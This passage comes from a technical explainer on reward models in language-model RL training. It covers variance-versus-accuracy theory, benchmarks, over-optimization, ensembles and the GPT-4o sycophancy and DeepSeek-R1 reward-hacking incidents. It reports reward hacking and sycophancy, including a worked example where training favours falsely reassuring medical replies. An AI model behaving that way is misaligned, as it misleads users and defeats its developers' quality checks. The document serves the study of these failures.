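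The result is less paradoxical than it sounds, because this "inaccurate" reward model is right about the one answer that training needs to find. The full theorem covers almost any two levels of accuracy, so it is no reason to prefer inaccurate reward models.

According to the third theorem, which reward model trains better depends on the policy. The proof uses two reward models. Each gives a high score to one good answer, different for each model, and the lowest score to everything else. A policy that often writes the first answer and almost never the second learns quickly from the model that rewards the first, and arbitrarily slowly from the other. The result reverses for a policy that often writes the second answer and almost never the first, even if both policies start with the same average gold score.

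All three theorems assume infinitely small steps and exact gradients, which average over every possible answer instead of a sample. The first covers ordinary language models, but the other two cover only *tabular* policies, which have a separate adjustable number for each answer. Because a language model shares its parameters across answers, making one story more likely can also favor similar stories over different ones, which doesn't happen in a tabular policy.

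### The experiments

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and trained five reward models for it. The reward models differed in the share of their training prompts, from none to all, that came with pairs of the policy's own answers. The remaining prompts came with pairs of answers from other models. ArmoRM, a public reward model, labelled every pair and supplied the gold score. The researchers also built a perfectly accurate but low-variance reward model by multiplying the gold score by 0.001 on half the prompts.

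| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers (%) | Accuracy on other models' answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Gold score, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| Gold score itself | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

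The researchers first put all the scores on the same overall scale, so a variance of 0.630 means that roughly 63 per cent of the spread is between answers to the same prompt and the rest between prompts.

The perfectly accurate, low-variance reward model raised the gold score much more slowly than the less accurate ones. For roughly the first pass through the training prompts, training on one of the learned reward models even worked better than training on the gold score directly. But with longer training, policies trained on a learned reward levelled off sooner, and their gold score could fall. Accurate reward models typically kept the policy closer to the starting model at any given gold score.

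After half a pass through the prompts, the rise in the gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers, the figure developers usually look up. Both correlations come from six reward models, one of which the researchers had designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. The 0.83 was also the highest correlation for variance across four set-ups. It was 0.41 with a smaller policy, 0.39 with the smaller policy and a different gold score, and 0.26 when the smaller policy's supervised fine-tuning used the reward models' training data. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the rise in the gold score better than variance alone in all four set-ups, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.94.

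A second experiment used four public reward models to train several policies. For a one-billion-parameter Llama model after SFT, the best trainer was RM-Tulu-V2-8B, which had scored 74.5 on the first version of RewardBench, a standard accuracy benchmark. It raised the gold score by 0.320, compared with 0.278 for GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, which had scored 90.9. For the instruction-tuned Llama of the same size, GRM-Llama did best, at 0.124, and RM-Tulu did worst, at 0.097. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was too inaccurate to ever produce the largest rise in the gold score.

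The paper's experiments used reward models of up to 8 billion parameters and policies of up to about 3 billion. No people judged the results, so the gold score may share some of the learned rewards' faults.

### What GRPO changes

These runs used RLOO, which subtracts the average score of the other answers to the same prompt from each answer's score and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Each prompt had two answers, so the advantage is the gap between their scores. If the scores are a thousand times closer together, the updates are a thousand times smaller.

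GRPO cancels this effect by dividing by the group's standard deviation. If a group contains one dull, one passable and one good story, reward models 1 and 2 both produce advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22. Shrinking all the scores for a prompt, as in the second theorem and the low-variance experiment, should therefore do little harm under GRPO. Razin and colleagues didn't run GRPO with their perfectly accurate, low-variance reward model, so their most striking result is untested for the algorithm that most of the studies here use.

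Low variance can still cause trouble in two ways, the first of which is noise. Suppose every score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. These errors almost never reverse the order of the passable and good stories under reward model 1, but they do so 44 per cent of the time under reward model 2, and GRPO turns each reversal into a full-sized update. Razin and colleagues object similarly to multiplying all rewards by a constant, because this amplifies the noise in the gradient along with the signal. In their preliminary tests, multiplying the rewards did not change the trends.

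*p1* (2026) offers some support from a related problem, the search for a better system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request). Across ten competition mathematics problems, the training reward improved more on problems where the choice of system prompt affected the score more, and the relationship was roughly linear. On IFBench, scores varied much more between system prompts than between sampled responses, so better prompts were easy to identify. On the mathematics problems, the differences between prompts were often too small to detect. Training on open-ended text has the same difficulty of finding a small real difference among noisy scores, though the experiment didn't involve such text.

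The policy may also fail to sample the answers that the reward model separates. Fewer than one in a hundred of policy A's groups of eight would contain the excellent story. In the remaining groups, GRPO can only enlarge the tiny gaps between the other three stories. The third theorem relies on this situation, so its practical lesson still applies to GRPO.

Razin and colleagues repeated the comparison of public reward models with GRPO, on three policies of about one billion parameters. They again sampled two answers per prompt, so standard GRPO's advantages are +1 and −1 however far apart the scores are. The reward models still differed as trainers. For the Pythia policy, GRM-Gemma-2-2B and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B both ordered 70.0 per cent of the policy's answer pairs correctly, but the gold score rose by 0.131 with the first and 0.067 with the second, even though the second had the higher variance.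 For the Llama model after SFT, the differences between the four reward models were within the variation between runs.

Neither accuracy nor variance explains the Pythia result. A likely reason is that two reward models can make the same number of mistakes, but on different kinds of answer.

### Good scores that don't carry over

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) examined many more reward models to see whether a benchmark score predicts usefulness. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In most areas, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing would score 25 per cent.

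They first used 113 reward models for best-of-N selection, which leaves the policy unchanged. A Tülu 3 model with 8 billion parameters wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and each reward model picked one. A reward model's average result across seven tasks had a correlation of 0.87 with its benchmark score. This fits a proof by Razin and colleagues that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, which uses only the ranking of the answers. Most of the seven tasks had checkable answers, though, so the correlation may be weaker for essays or stories.

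Malik and colleagues then trained the same Tülu model with PPO, using 17 reward models, and averaged the results over nine tasks. The starting model scored 54.1, and a version trained directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, scored 60.3. Among reward models that suited the policy, a very low benchmark score was a rough sign that the trained policy would do poorly. But reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that scored close to 60.3.

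The reporting method may have further reduced the measured differences between reward models. For each reward model, the researchers reported the best saved version of the policy across a variety of settings, so a run that peaked early and then deteriorated could score as well as one that stayed stable.

Some reward models with high scores trained the policy badly. The largest drops occurred when the reward model came from a different lineage than the policy, for example when a reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct trained the Tülu policy. Both descend from the same Llama base model and differ only in their later fine-tuning. Lowering the KL weight didn't close this gap. Results also fell when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO.

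Malik and colleagues don't establish why lineage matters so much. A mismatched reward model may be less accurate on the policy's own answers, or may give them more similar scores, but they didn't measure either. A mismatch also doesn't always prevent improvement. In the experiments by Razin and colleagues, Pythia policies improved when trained with reward models built on Llama and Gemma, although the gains were measured only with another reward model. It is therefore safer for a developer to test a reward model on the policy it will train. Razin and colleagues estimated reward variance from 500 prompts with ten answers each, which needs no human labels.

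High variance alone isn't a reason to choose a reward model for open-ended tasks. If a comic story and an equally good sad one score 9 and 3, the variance is high and training will quickly make the policy write comedy. The Ties section of RewardBench 2 tests for this kind of fault with requests such as naming a color of the rainbow, which has seven right answers. A reward model does well if the score gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones. Ties scores were only weakly related to the downstream results, perhaps because few of the downstream tasks have several equally good answers.

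Ma and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026 on open-ended personal questions. They used six reward models for best-of-N selection and PPO with a policy of only half a billion parameters. A language model graded the answers against each user's own criteria. The rank correlation between accuracy on their benchmark and the quality of the answers was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. They call their benchmark a faithful predictor of training results, and it predicted them better than two earlier personalized test sets did. But with six reward models, a rank correlation is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level only if it reaches about 0.89. The study therefore neither confirms nor refutes the strong best-of-N result on RewardBench 2, though it suggests that such a close relationship can't be assumed when users want different things.

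### Errors among the best answers

Mistakes about good answers do more damage than mistakes about bad ones, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) show mathematically in *Chasing the Tail*. They start from the exact solution of the training objective, in which each answer's probability grows with the exponential of its score. They rescale the gold and proxy scores so that both are spread evenly between 0 and 1 over the starting model's answers. The trained policy's chance of beating a random answer from the starting model is then

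$$\text{win rate}=\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

where *q*(*u*) is the gold score of an answer whose proxy score is *u*, and β is the KL weight. The exponential gives most of the weight to high proxy scores. With β at 0.1, an answer at the very top counts about 148 times as much as one in the middle.

Suppose one reward model ranks the better half of the answers correctly but reverses the order within the worse half. Another does the opposite. Each gets three quarters of all pairs right, so a benchmark would rate them equally. The formula gives very different win rates:

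| KL weight β | KL from the starting model | No errors (%) | Worse half reversed (%) | Better half reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 58 | 57 | 56 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 90 | 90 | 60 |
| 0.01 | 3.6 | 99 | 99 | 51 |

With light training, it hardly matters which answers the reward model scores wrongly. As the policy moves further from its starting point, errors on the worse half of answers become harmless because the policy stops writing those answers, but errors on the better half wipe out almost all of the gain from training.

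The calculation assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, whereas Razin and colleagues study how long training takes to make progress. It also assumes that answers of equal quality get equal proxy scores, which rules out a bias towards length or formatting. Real reward models have such biases, so the table illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict the size of the effect.

A strong policy has this problem from the first update. It seldom writes a plainly bad answer, so a reward model's ability to reject bad answers does little to improve it. Its answers may also be harder for a reward model to tell apart. In the tests by Razin and colleagues, the variance in rewards from the four public reward models was only a little over half as large for the instruction-tuned one-billion-parameter Llama as for the SFT version.

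Zhang and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy using rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote from the prompts alone. On pairs of answers from Qwen3-8B-Base, the policy they were training, the rubric scores agreed with GPT-4.1's preferences 66.2 per cent of the time. On pairs from the stronger Qwen3-8B, agreement fell to 40.3 per cent. The researchers counted ties as errors, so the second figure doesn't mean that the rubrics did worse than guessing, though a tie between two good answers is also a failure for training.

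The researchers then had GPT-4.1 compare strong answers from other models and add criteria that told them apart. After four such comparisons per prompt, agreement rose by 8.9 points on the stronger pairs and by 2.7 on the weaker ones. They ran GRPO with each set of rubrics and compared the trained policies with Qwen3-8B:

| Rubrics | General prompts, win rate (%) | Health, win rate (%) | Finance, win rate (%) |
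|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 31.3 | 21.7 | 37.2 |
| Refined with one pair from a weaker model | 33.5 | 22.4 | 39.1 |
| Refined with one pair from a stronger model | 36.8 | 26.5 | 42.2 |
| Refined with four varied pairs from strong models | 39.7 | 34.4 | 49.6 |

The pattern supports the theory, though accuracy among the best answers doesn't fully explain it. The varied pairs produced the best policies, but agreement on the stronger answers was 47.9 per cent with the varied pairs and 49.2 per cent with four less varied pairs. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4.1 also both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, so a policy could raise its win rate by learning GPT-4.1's particular preferences. HealthBench is a more independent check because it uses criteria from medical experts, and the score there rose from 0.300 with the original rubrics to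 0.351 with the most refined ones.

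## How the score can rise while quality falls

If a reward model makes mistakes about which answers are good, more training on its score (the proxy score) can make the policy worse. Typically the gold score rises at first, levels off and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimization. It is a case of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

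### A reward model in place of people

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this rise and fall systematically. Paying people to judge every stage of every run would have cost too much, so the researchers instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from Ouyang and colleagues, which they treated as the gold standard. They scored 100,000 pairs of answers with this gold model and marked the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then used 90,000 of these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

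They optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each proxy using PPO without a KL penalty and, separately, best-of-N selection, which samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The distribution of the kept answers has a KL divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N from the starting model's distribution.

One prompt in Gao and colleagues' experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples to choose from, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it picked a muddled answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes that the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold model makes mistakes too, and the experiment can't measure them. Gao and colleagues call the gap between gold scores and what people want the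 main limitation of their work.

### Two curves and their peaks

Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Averaged over many prompts, the gold score followed one formula for best-of-N and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The starting model's score counts as zero. The coefficient *a* governs the early gain and *b* the later loss, and both take different values for the two methods. To find the peaks, set the slopes to zero:

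$$a-2b\,d=0\;\Rightarrow\; d=\frac{a}{2b}\qquad\qquad a-b\log d-b=0\;\Rightarrow\; d=e^{\,a/b-1}$$

Substituting these distances into the formulas gives maximum scores of *a*²/(4*b*) for best-of-N and *b*·e^(*a*/*b* − 1) for reinforcement learning. The best-of-N maximum occurs at a distance of *a*/(2*b*), which one caption in the paper mistakenly gives as the maximum score.

The following example uses invented coefficients. They are *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25 for best-of-N, and *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.2 for reinforcement learning.

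| KL divergence | *d* | N needed for best-of-N | Gold score, best-of-N | Gold score, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 148 | 1.00 (peak) | 0.92 |
| 9 | 3 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.14 |
| 16 | 4 | 24 million | 0 | 1.29 |
| 55 | 7.4 | out of reach | – | 1.48 (peak) |
| 100 | 10 | out of reach | – | 1.39 |
| 400 | 20 | out of reach | – | 0.02 |

The example follows the same pattern as the real results. Reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than best-of-N to raise the gold score and to lower it, and its peak gold score was higher. The same KL divergence therefore doesn't represent the same amount of optimization in both methods.

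Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data with N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning fits less well near the start, where it implies an infinite slope.

The gold score peaked higher with larger proxies. For reinforcement learning, one value of *a* fitted every proxy size, while *b* shrank as the proxy grew. In the invented example, cutting *b* from 0.2 to 0.15 doubles the peak score, from 1.5 to 3.0. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons four times didn't raise the gold score, but collecting four times as many did.

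A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than the smaller one because it started from a higher score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is weak evidence about today's much larger models, because the comparison covers only two policy sizes.

The same curve appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to policies trained directly on preference pairs, using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting the training objective for length didn't remove the decline in quality.

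Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a given amount of preference data lets a developer optimize. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. In a simplified model where the gold scores of answers follow a normal distribution, they proved that the gain over the starting model is at most

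$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores, *K* the KL divergence allowed, *M* the number of comparisons and *p* the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model can't raise this limit. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the useful *K* by only about 0.7.

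In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, the peak gold score did grow roughly with √log *M*, which rises by only 40 per cent as the number of comparisons, *M*, goes from 600 to 300,000. A curve in log *M* fitted nearly as well, so the exact form is uncertain. Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts, and part of the gain from more data may come from a greater variety of prompts. They tested best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled answers, but did not train a policy.

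### Selecting for a score selects for its errors

Suppose the proxy score of an answer is its gold score plus an error, *r* = *g* + *z*, where *g* and *z* are independent, normally distributed and zero on average. The covariance of *g* with *r* is then just the variance of *g*, so the best prediction of the gold score from the proxy score is

$$\mathbb{E}[g\mid r]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(g)}{\mathrm{Var}(g)+\mathrm{Var}(z)}\;r$$

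If quality and error vary equally, an answer that scores four points above the mean is, on average, only two points above the mean in quality, and the other two points are error in its favour. Answers with top scores therefore tend to be both good and overrated, and stronger selection for high scores increases the error in their favour.

This explains why gains are smaller than the proxy score suggests, but not why quality falls, because in the formula a higher proxy score always predicts a higher gold score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. The policy moves into that range because scores there are high. The reward model's errors are no longer independent of quality there.

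### The KL-penalized optimum

The exact solution of the training objective shows when the turn comes. Written out for a KL weight of β, with a factor *Z*(*x*) that makes the probabilities add up to 1, it is

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

To see why this is the optimum, solve the equation for *r* and substitute the result into the objective. For any policy π,

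$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$$

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the maximum is at π = π_β.

Now let λ = 1/β, so that a larger λ means a weaker penalty. Differentiating the average scores under this policy gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\mathbb{E}[r]=\mathrm{Var}(r)\qquad\qquad\frac{d}{d\lambda}\mathbb{E}[g]=\mathrm{Cov}(g,r)$$

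A variance can't be negative, so the proxy score never falls as the penalty weakens. The gold score rises only while its covariance with the proxy score is positive across the answers the policy currently writes, and it falls once that covariance is negative.

This example uses invented scores for three kinds of reply to the woman with the tight chest. A vague reply has proxy and gold scores of 0, and a careful reply has a score of 1 on both. A falsely reassuring reply has a proxy score of 2 and a gold score of −1, but the starting model writes one only once in a thousand replies.

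| KL weight β | Vague (%) | Careful (%) | Falsely reassuring (%) | Average proxy score | Average gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0 | 49.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 26.8 | 72.8 | 0.4 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 11.8 | 86.9 | 1.3 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 76.7 | 22.8 | 1.22 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 97.8 | 1.98 | −0.96 |

At first, training mostly replaces vague replies with careful ones, and both scores rise. Once the vague replies are nearly gone, the main way to raise the proxy score is to replace careful replies with false reassurance.

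The penalty protects quality if the bad answer is rare enough at the start and its extra score is small enough. Here, careful replies stay more common if the one-point difference is less than β log(0.499/0.001), so β must be above about 0.16. A developer can't calculate this threshold in practice, because it depends on errors nobody has found yet.

A KL penalty may also do no more than limit how far training goes. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's weight in PPO, policies at the same KL divergence had the same gold score, whatever the weight. The penalty acted like stopping the run early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

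### When errors are rare but very large

The table assumes that the bad answer's score is only a little too high. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied errors without such a limit in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above *t* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *t*. They prove that if the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from that model is arbitrarily close to zero. When the heavy tail comes from the reward's errors rather than from real quality, such a policy may be no better than the starting model.

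The proof uses a policy that almost always behaves like the starting model but occasionally writes an answer with an enormous score. Suppose the policy needs to raise its average reward by about ten points, using answers that score above *t*. It must write them with probability 10/*t*. The cost depends on how rare they were at the start:

| Score *t* | Share of such answers in the new policy | KL if the starting probability is 1/*t*² (heavy tail) | KL if it is e^(−*t*) (light tail) |
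|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, exploiting answers with higher scores incurs a smaller KL penalty, so the penalty hardly discourages it. With a light tail, extreme answers are so improbable at the start that the penalty for exploiting them doesn't shrink as their scores rise. Kwa and colleagues show that weakening the penalty raises the gold score without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has a light tail but no upper limit.

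They then looked for heavy tails in two public reward models. Scores for random token sequences and for text from a Llama chat model were mostly consistent with light tails. They also used a search algorithm to find high-scoring sequences. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that writing it 1 per cent of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average score by about 0.02.

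This failure is therefore unlikely with reward models like these, though two models from 2024 or earlier are a small sample. Light tails don't rule out the ordinary rise and fall, which happens in the example of the three replies even though every proxy score is between 0 and 2. Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge that errors probably aren't independent of quality in practice.

### Bounded and reshaped rewards

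Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents this catastrophic case. If scores run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the optimum can make an answer at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as before. An answer that starts at one in a billion stays below one in 45,000. But this limit does not protect against a bad answer that starts at one in a thousand. The bound must apply to each answer's score. Kwa and colleagues show that capping the average reward instead can make matters worse, because once the average is near its cap, reducing the KL divergence raises the objective more than improving the answers does.

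A developer can also reshape scores with a curve that flattens at the top, such as 1/(1 + e^(−*r*)), where *r* is the original score. Scores of 4 and 8 become 0.982 and 0.9997, so the extra four points add less than 0.02. This weakens the incentive to push scores to extremes, but it also shrinks the score gap between good and excellent answers.

Reshaping has less effect with GRPO, because dividing by the group's standard deviation undoes part of it. GRPO also limits how large an advantage can be. In a group of 16, none can exceed √15, or about 3.9, so a score of a million can't dominate an update. Training can still reinforce the answer that received that score every time it appears.

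### Stopping early

The curves also show that stopping too early is safer than stopping too late. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, a run that stops at half the peak's distance *d*, which is a quarter of its KL divergence, achieves 85 per cent of the maximum gain, whatever the coefficients. A run that continues to twice the peak's distance achieves 61 per cent, and one that reaches *e* (about 2.7) times the peak's distance ends with no gain.

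But stopping early can't raise the peak in quality, and the proxy score doesn't show where that peak is. Finding it takes a gold score, which on open-ended text means repeated human judgements or a second scorer with its own errors.

### Ensembles of reward models

Another approach is to train several reward models and distrust high scores when the models disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) uses five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. It compares three ways to combine their scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

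| Scores from five reward models | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 3, 3, 4, 2 | 4.0 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 4, 4, 4, 3, 4 | 3.8 | 3 | 3.7 |

In this invented example, one reward model scores the first answer far too high. That answer still has the higher mean score, but the second answer scores higher under the other two methods.

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, and proxies that mostly had 44 million parameters. With best-of-12,500, the ensembles scored about 30 per cent higher than the average single reward model. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate human disagreement, the advantage grew to about 75 per cent, though the abstract says up to 70. Scores did not decline with the minimum or the variance penalty, but they did with the mean when labels were noisy. These percentages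 compare results at the end of optimization, when the single models had already passed their peaks, so the advantage would be smaller if optimization against a single model were stopped at the right time.

With PPO, the two cautious methods reduced over-optimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to eliminate it, and its policy ended with a clearly lower gold score.

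An ensemble helps only if its members make different mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?* by pretraining five language models with different random seeds, then fine-tuning each into five reward models. On ordinary test pairs, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation below one percentage point. Yet when two reward models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on two of the tasks. Models that shared their pretraining agreed more, including on answers that the others scored lower.

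Ensembles of reward models with different pretraining worked better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, the kind Coste and colleagues used. Both were better than a single model, but some faults survived in every ensemble. Policies trained for factual summaries wrote too little, those trained for summary quality wrote too much, and assistants overused stock answer formats. All the reward models had learned from the same preference data and shared these biases, so their agreement did not show that the score was right.

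Combining scores also requires a common scale, because preference training doesn't determine what constant each reward model adds to its scores for a prompt. Without a correction, the minimum may just come from the model with the lowest constant. Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the training loss that keeps the scores near zero.

Using several reward models also takes extra memory and computation, so *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes estimating uncertainty from a single reward model. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), others have reduced these demands by giving one network several scoring layers or by averaging the parameters of several reward models. These methods don't remove bias that comes from the preference data.

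### DeepSeek-R1: 400 steps of preference rewards

Developers have met the same problem in large-scale training. In the second of DeepSeek-R1's two reinforcement learning stages, they used preference-based rewards and general instructions only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that more steps with these rewards may lead to reward hacking.

To build the data for their helpfulness reward model, the developers had a language model judge each pair of answers four times in random order, and they kept only pairs with a clear difference. They also kept the lengths of chosen and rejected answers similar overall. Despite these precautions, in one documented run the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a set of programming contests, fell.

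Codeforces problems have reliable answers, so the fall in performance was real. But Codeforces doesn't directly measure helpfulness, and the developers don't report whether people found the general answers worse. The run shows that training on a preference score can damage other abilities. The limit of 400 steps is one team's choice for one reward model, and they published no comparison with other limits.

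### GPT-4o: a reward from users' thumbs

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

The developers had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI had said earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

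The warning signs before release were weak. Automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the earlier version.

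The trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward used. If users give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, a sycophantic model scores well on both the reward and the trial, so the trial can't reveal the sycophancy. The expert testers' impressions were more useful because they didn't depend on those ratings.

The new reward's contribution is unknown. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. The company did not publish results for the update without the new reward.

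### Goblins in 2026

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced ChatGPT's growing use of the word "goblin" to a reward. Use of the word rose by 175 per cent after the release of GPT-5.1 and kept rising in later models. The main source was an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions. Its rate of goblin mentions per response was about 78 times the rate elsewhere.

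OpenAI compared answers that contained the words "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with these words. This bias was consistent enough for training to amplify it.

OpenAI applied this reward only with the Nerdy personality, yet during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that personality. Some of the model's outputs also became examples for later supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which could reinforce the habit. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. In Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI instructed the model not to bring up goblins.

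A goblin in a metaphor does little harm, and OpenAI doesn't report that the answers were otherwise worse. Staff and users noticed the habit by reading the answers. No failed evaluation or sudden jump in a training metric revealed the cause.

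## Rubrics marked by a language-model judge

A reader can trace a rubric score to the criteria that the answer met, but can't tell why a reward model gave an answer 7.3. Narrow criteria should also be easier for a small judge model to mark.

### From criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out the usual form of the method. The rubric for a prompt *x* has *k* criteria, each with a weight *w*_j. The judge's verdict *c*_j(*x*, *y*) is 1 if the answer *y* meets criterion *j* and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the normalized weighted sum:

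$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

With a single criterion, such as a match with the known solution, this is the ordinary rule-based reward for mathematics.

Language models wrote the rubrics from a reference answer to each prompt. Each rubric has 7 to 20 criteria, which the models labelled essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall (0.9). Pitfalls are worded positively, as in "avoids misinformation", so an answer earns the points by not making the mistake.

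A short invented rubric for the woman with the tight chest might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says which symptoms mean she should call an ambulance | 1.0 | not met | met |
| Explains that stress can tighten the chest but may not be the cause | 0.7 | met | not met |
| Suggests a breathing exercise | 0.3 | met | not met |
| Avoids telling her the symptom is harmless | 0.9 | met | met |

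Both replies score 1.9/2.9, or 0.66, though only reply B tells her when to call an ambulance.

The denominator makes scores comparable across prompts but has no effect on GRPO's advantages, because all the answers in a group share one rubric and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the denominator. The relative sizes of the weights do affect the advantages, and Gunjal and colleagues set them by hand. They found the fixed sum brittle and also tried a holistic score, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and rates the answer from 1 to 10. This method needs no numerical weights, but nobody can trace the rating back to particular criteria.

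### Gains over a plain rating

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, about 20,000 science prompts. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. The main baseline used the same judge to rate answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric.

In relative terms, the holistic rubric score beat that baseline by up to 31 per cent on HealthBench's 5,000 clinical conversations and by 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Rubrics written for each prompt did better than one list of generic criteria used for every prompt.

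In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4 |
| GRPO, rating without a rubric | 23.9 |
| GRPO, rating against a reference answer | 31.7 |
| GRPO, rubric by a language model without the reference | 32.0 |
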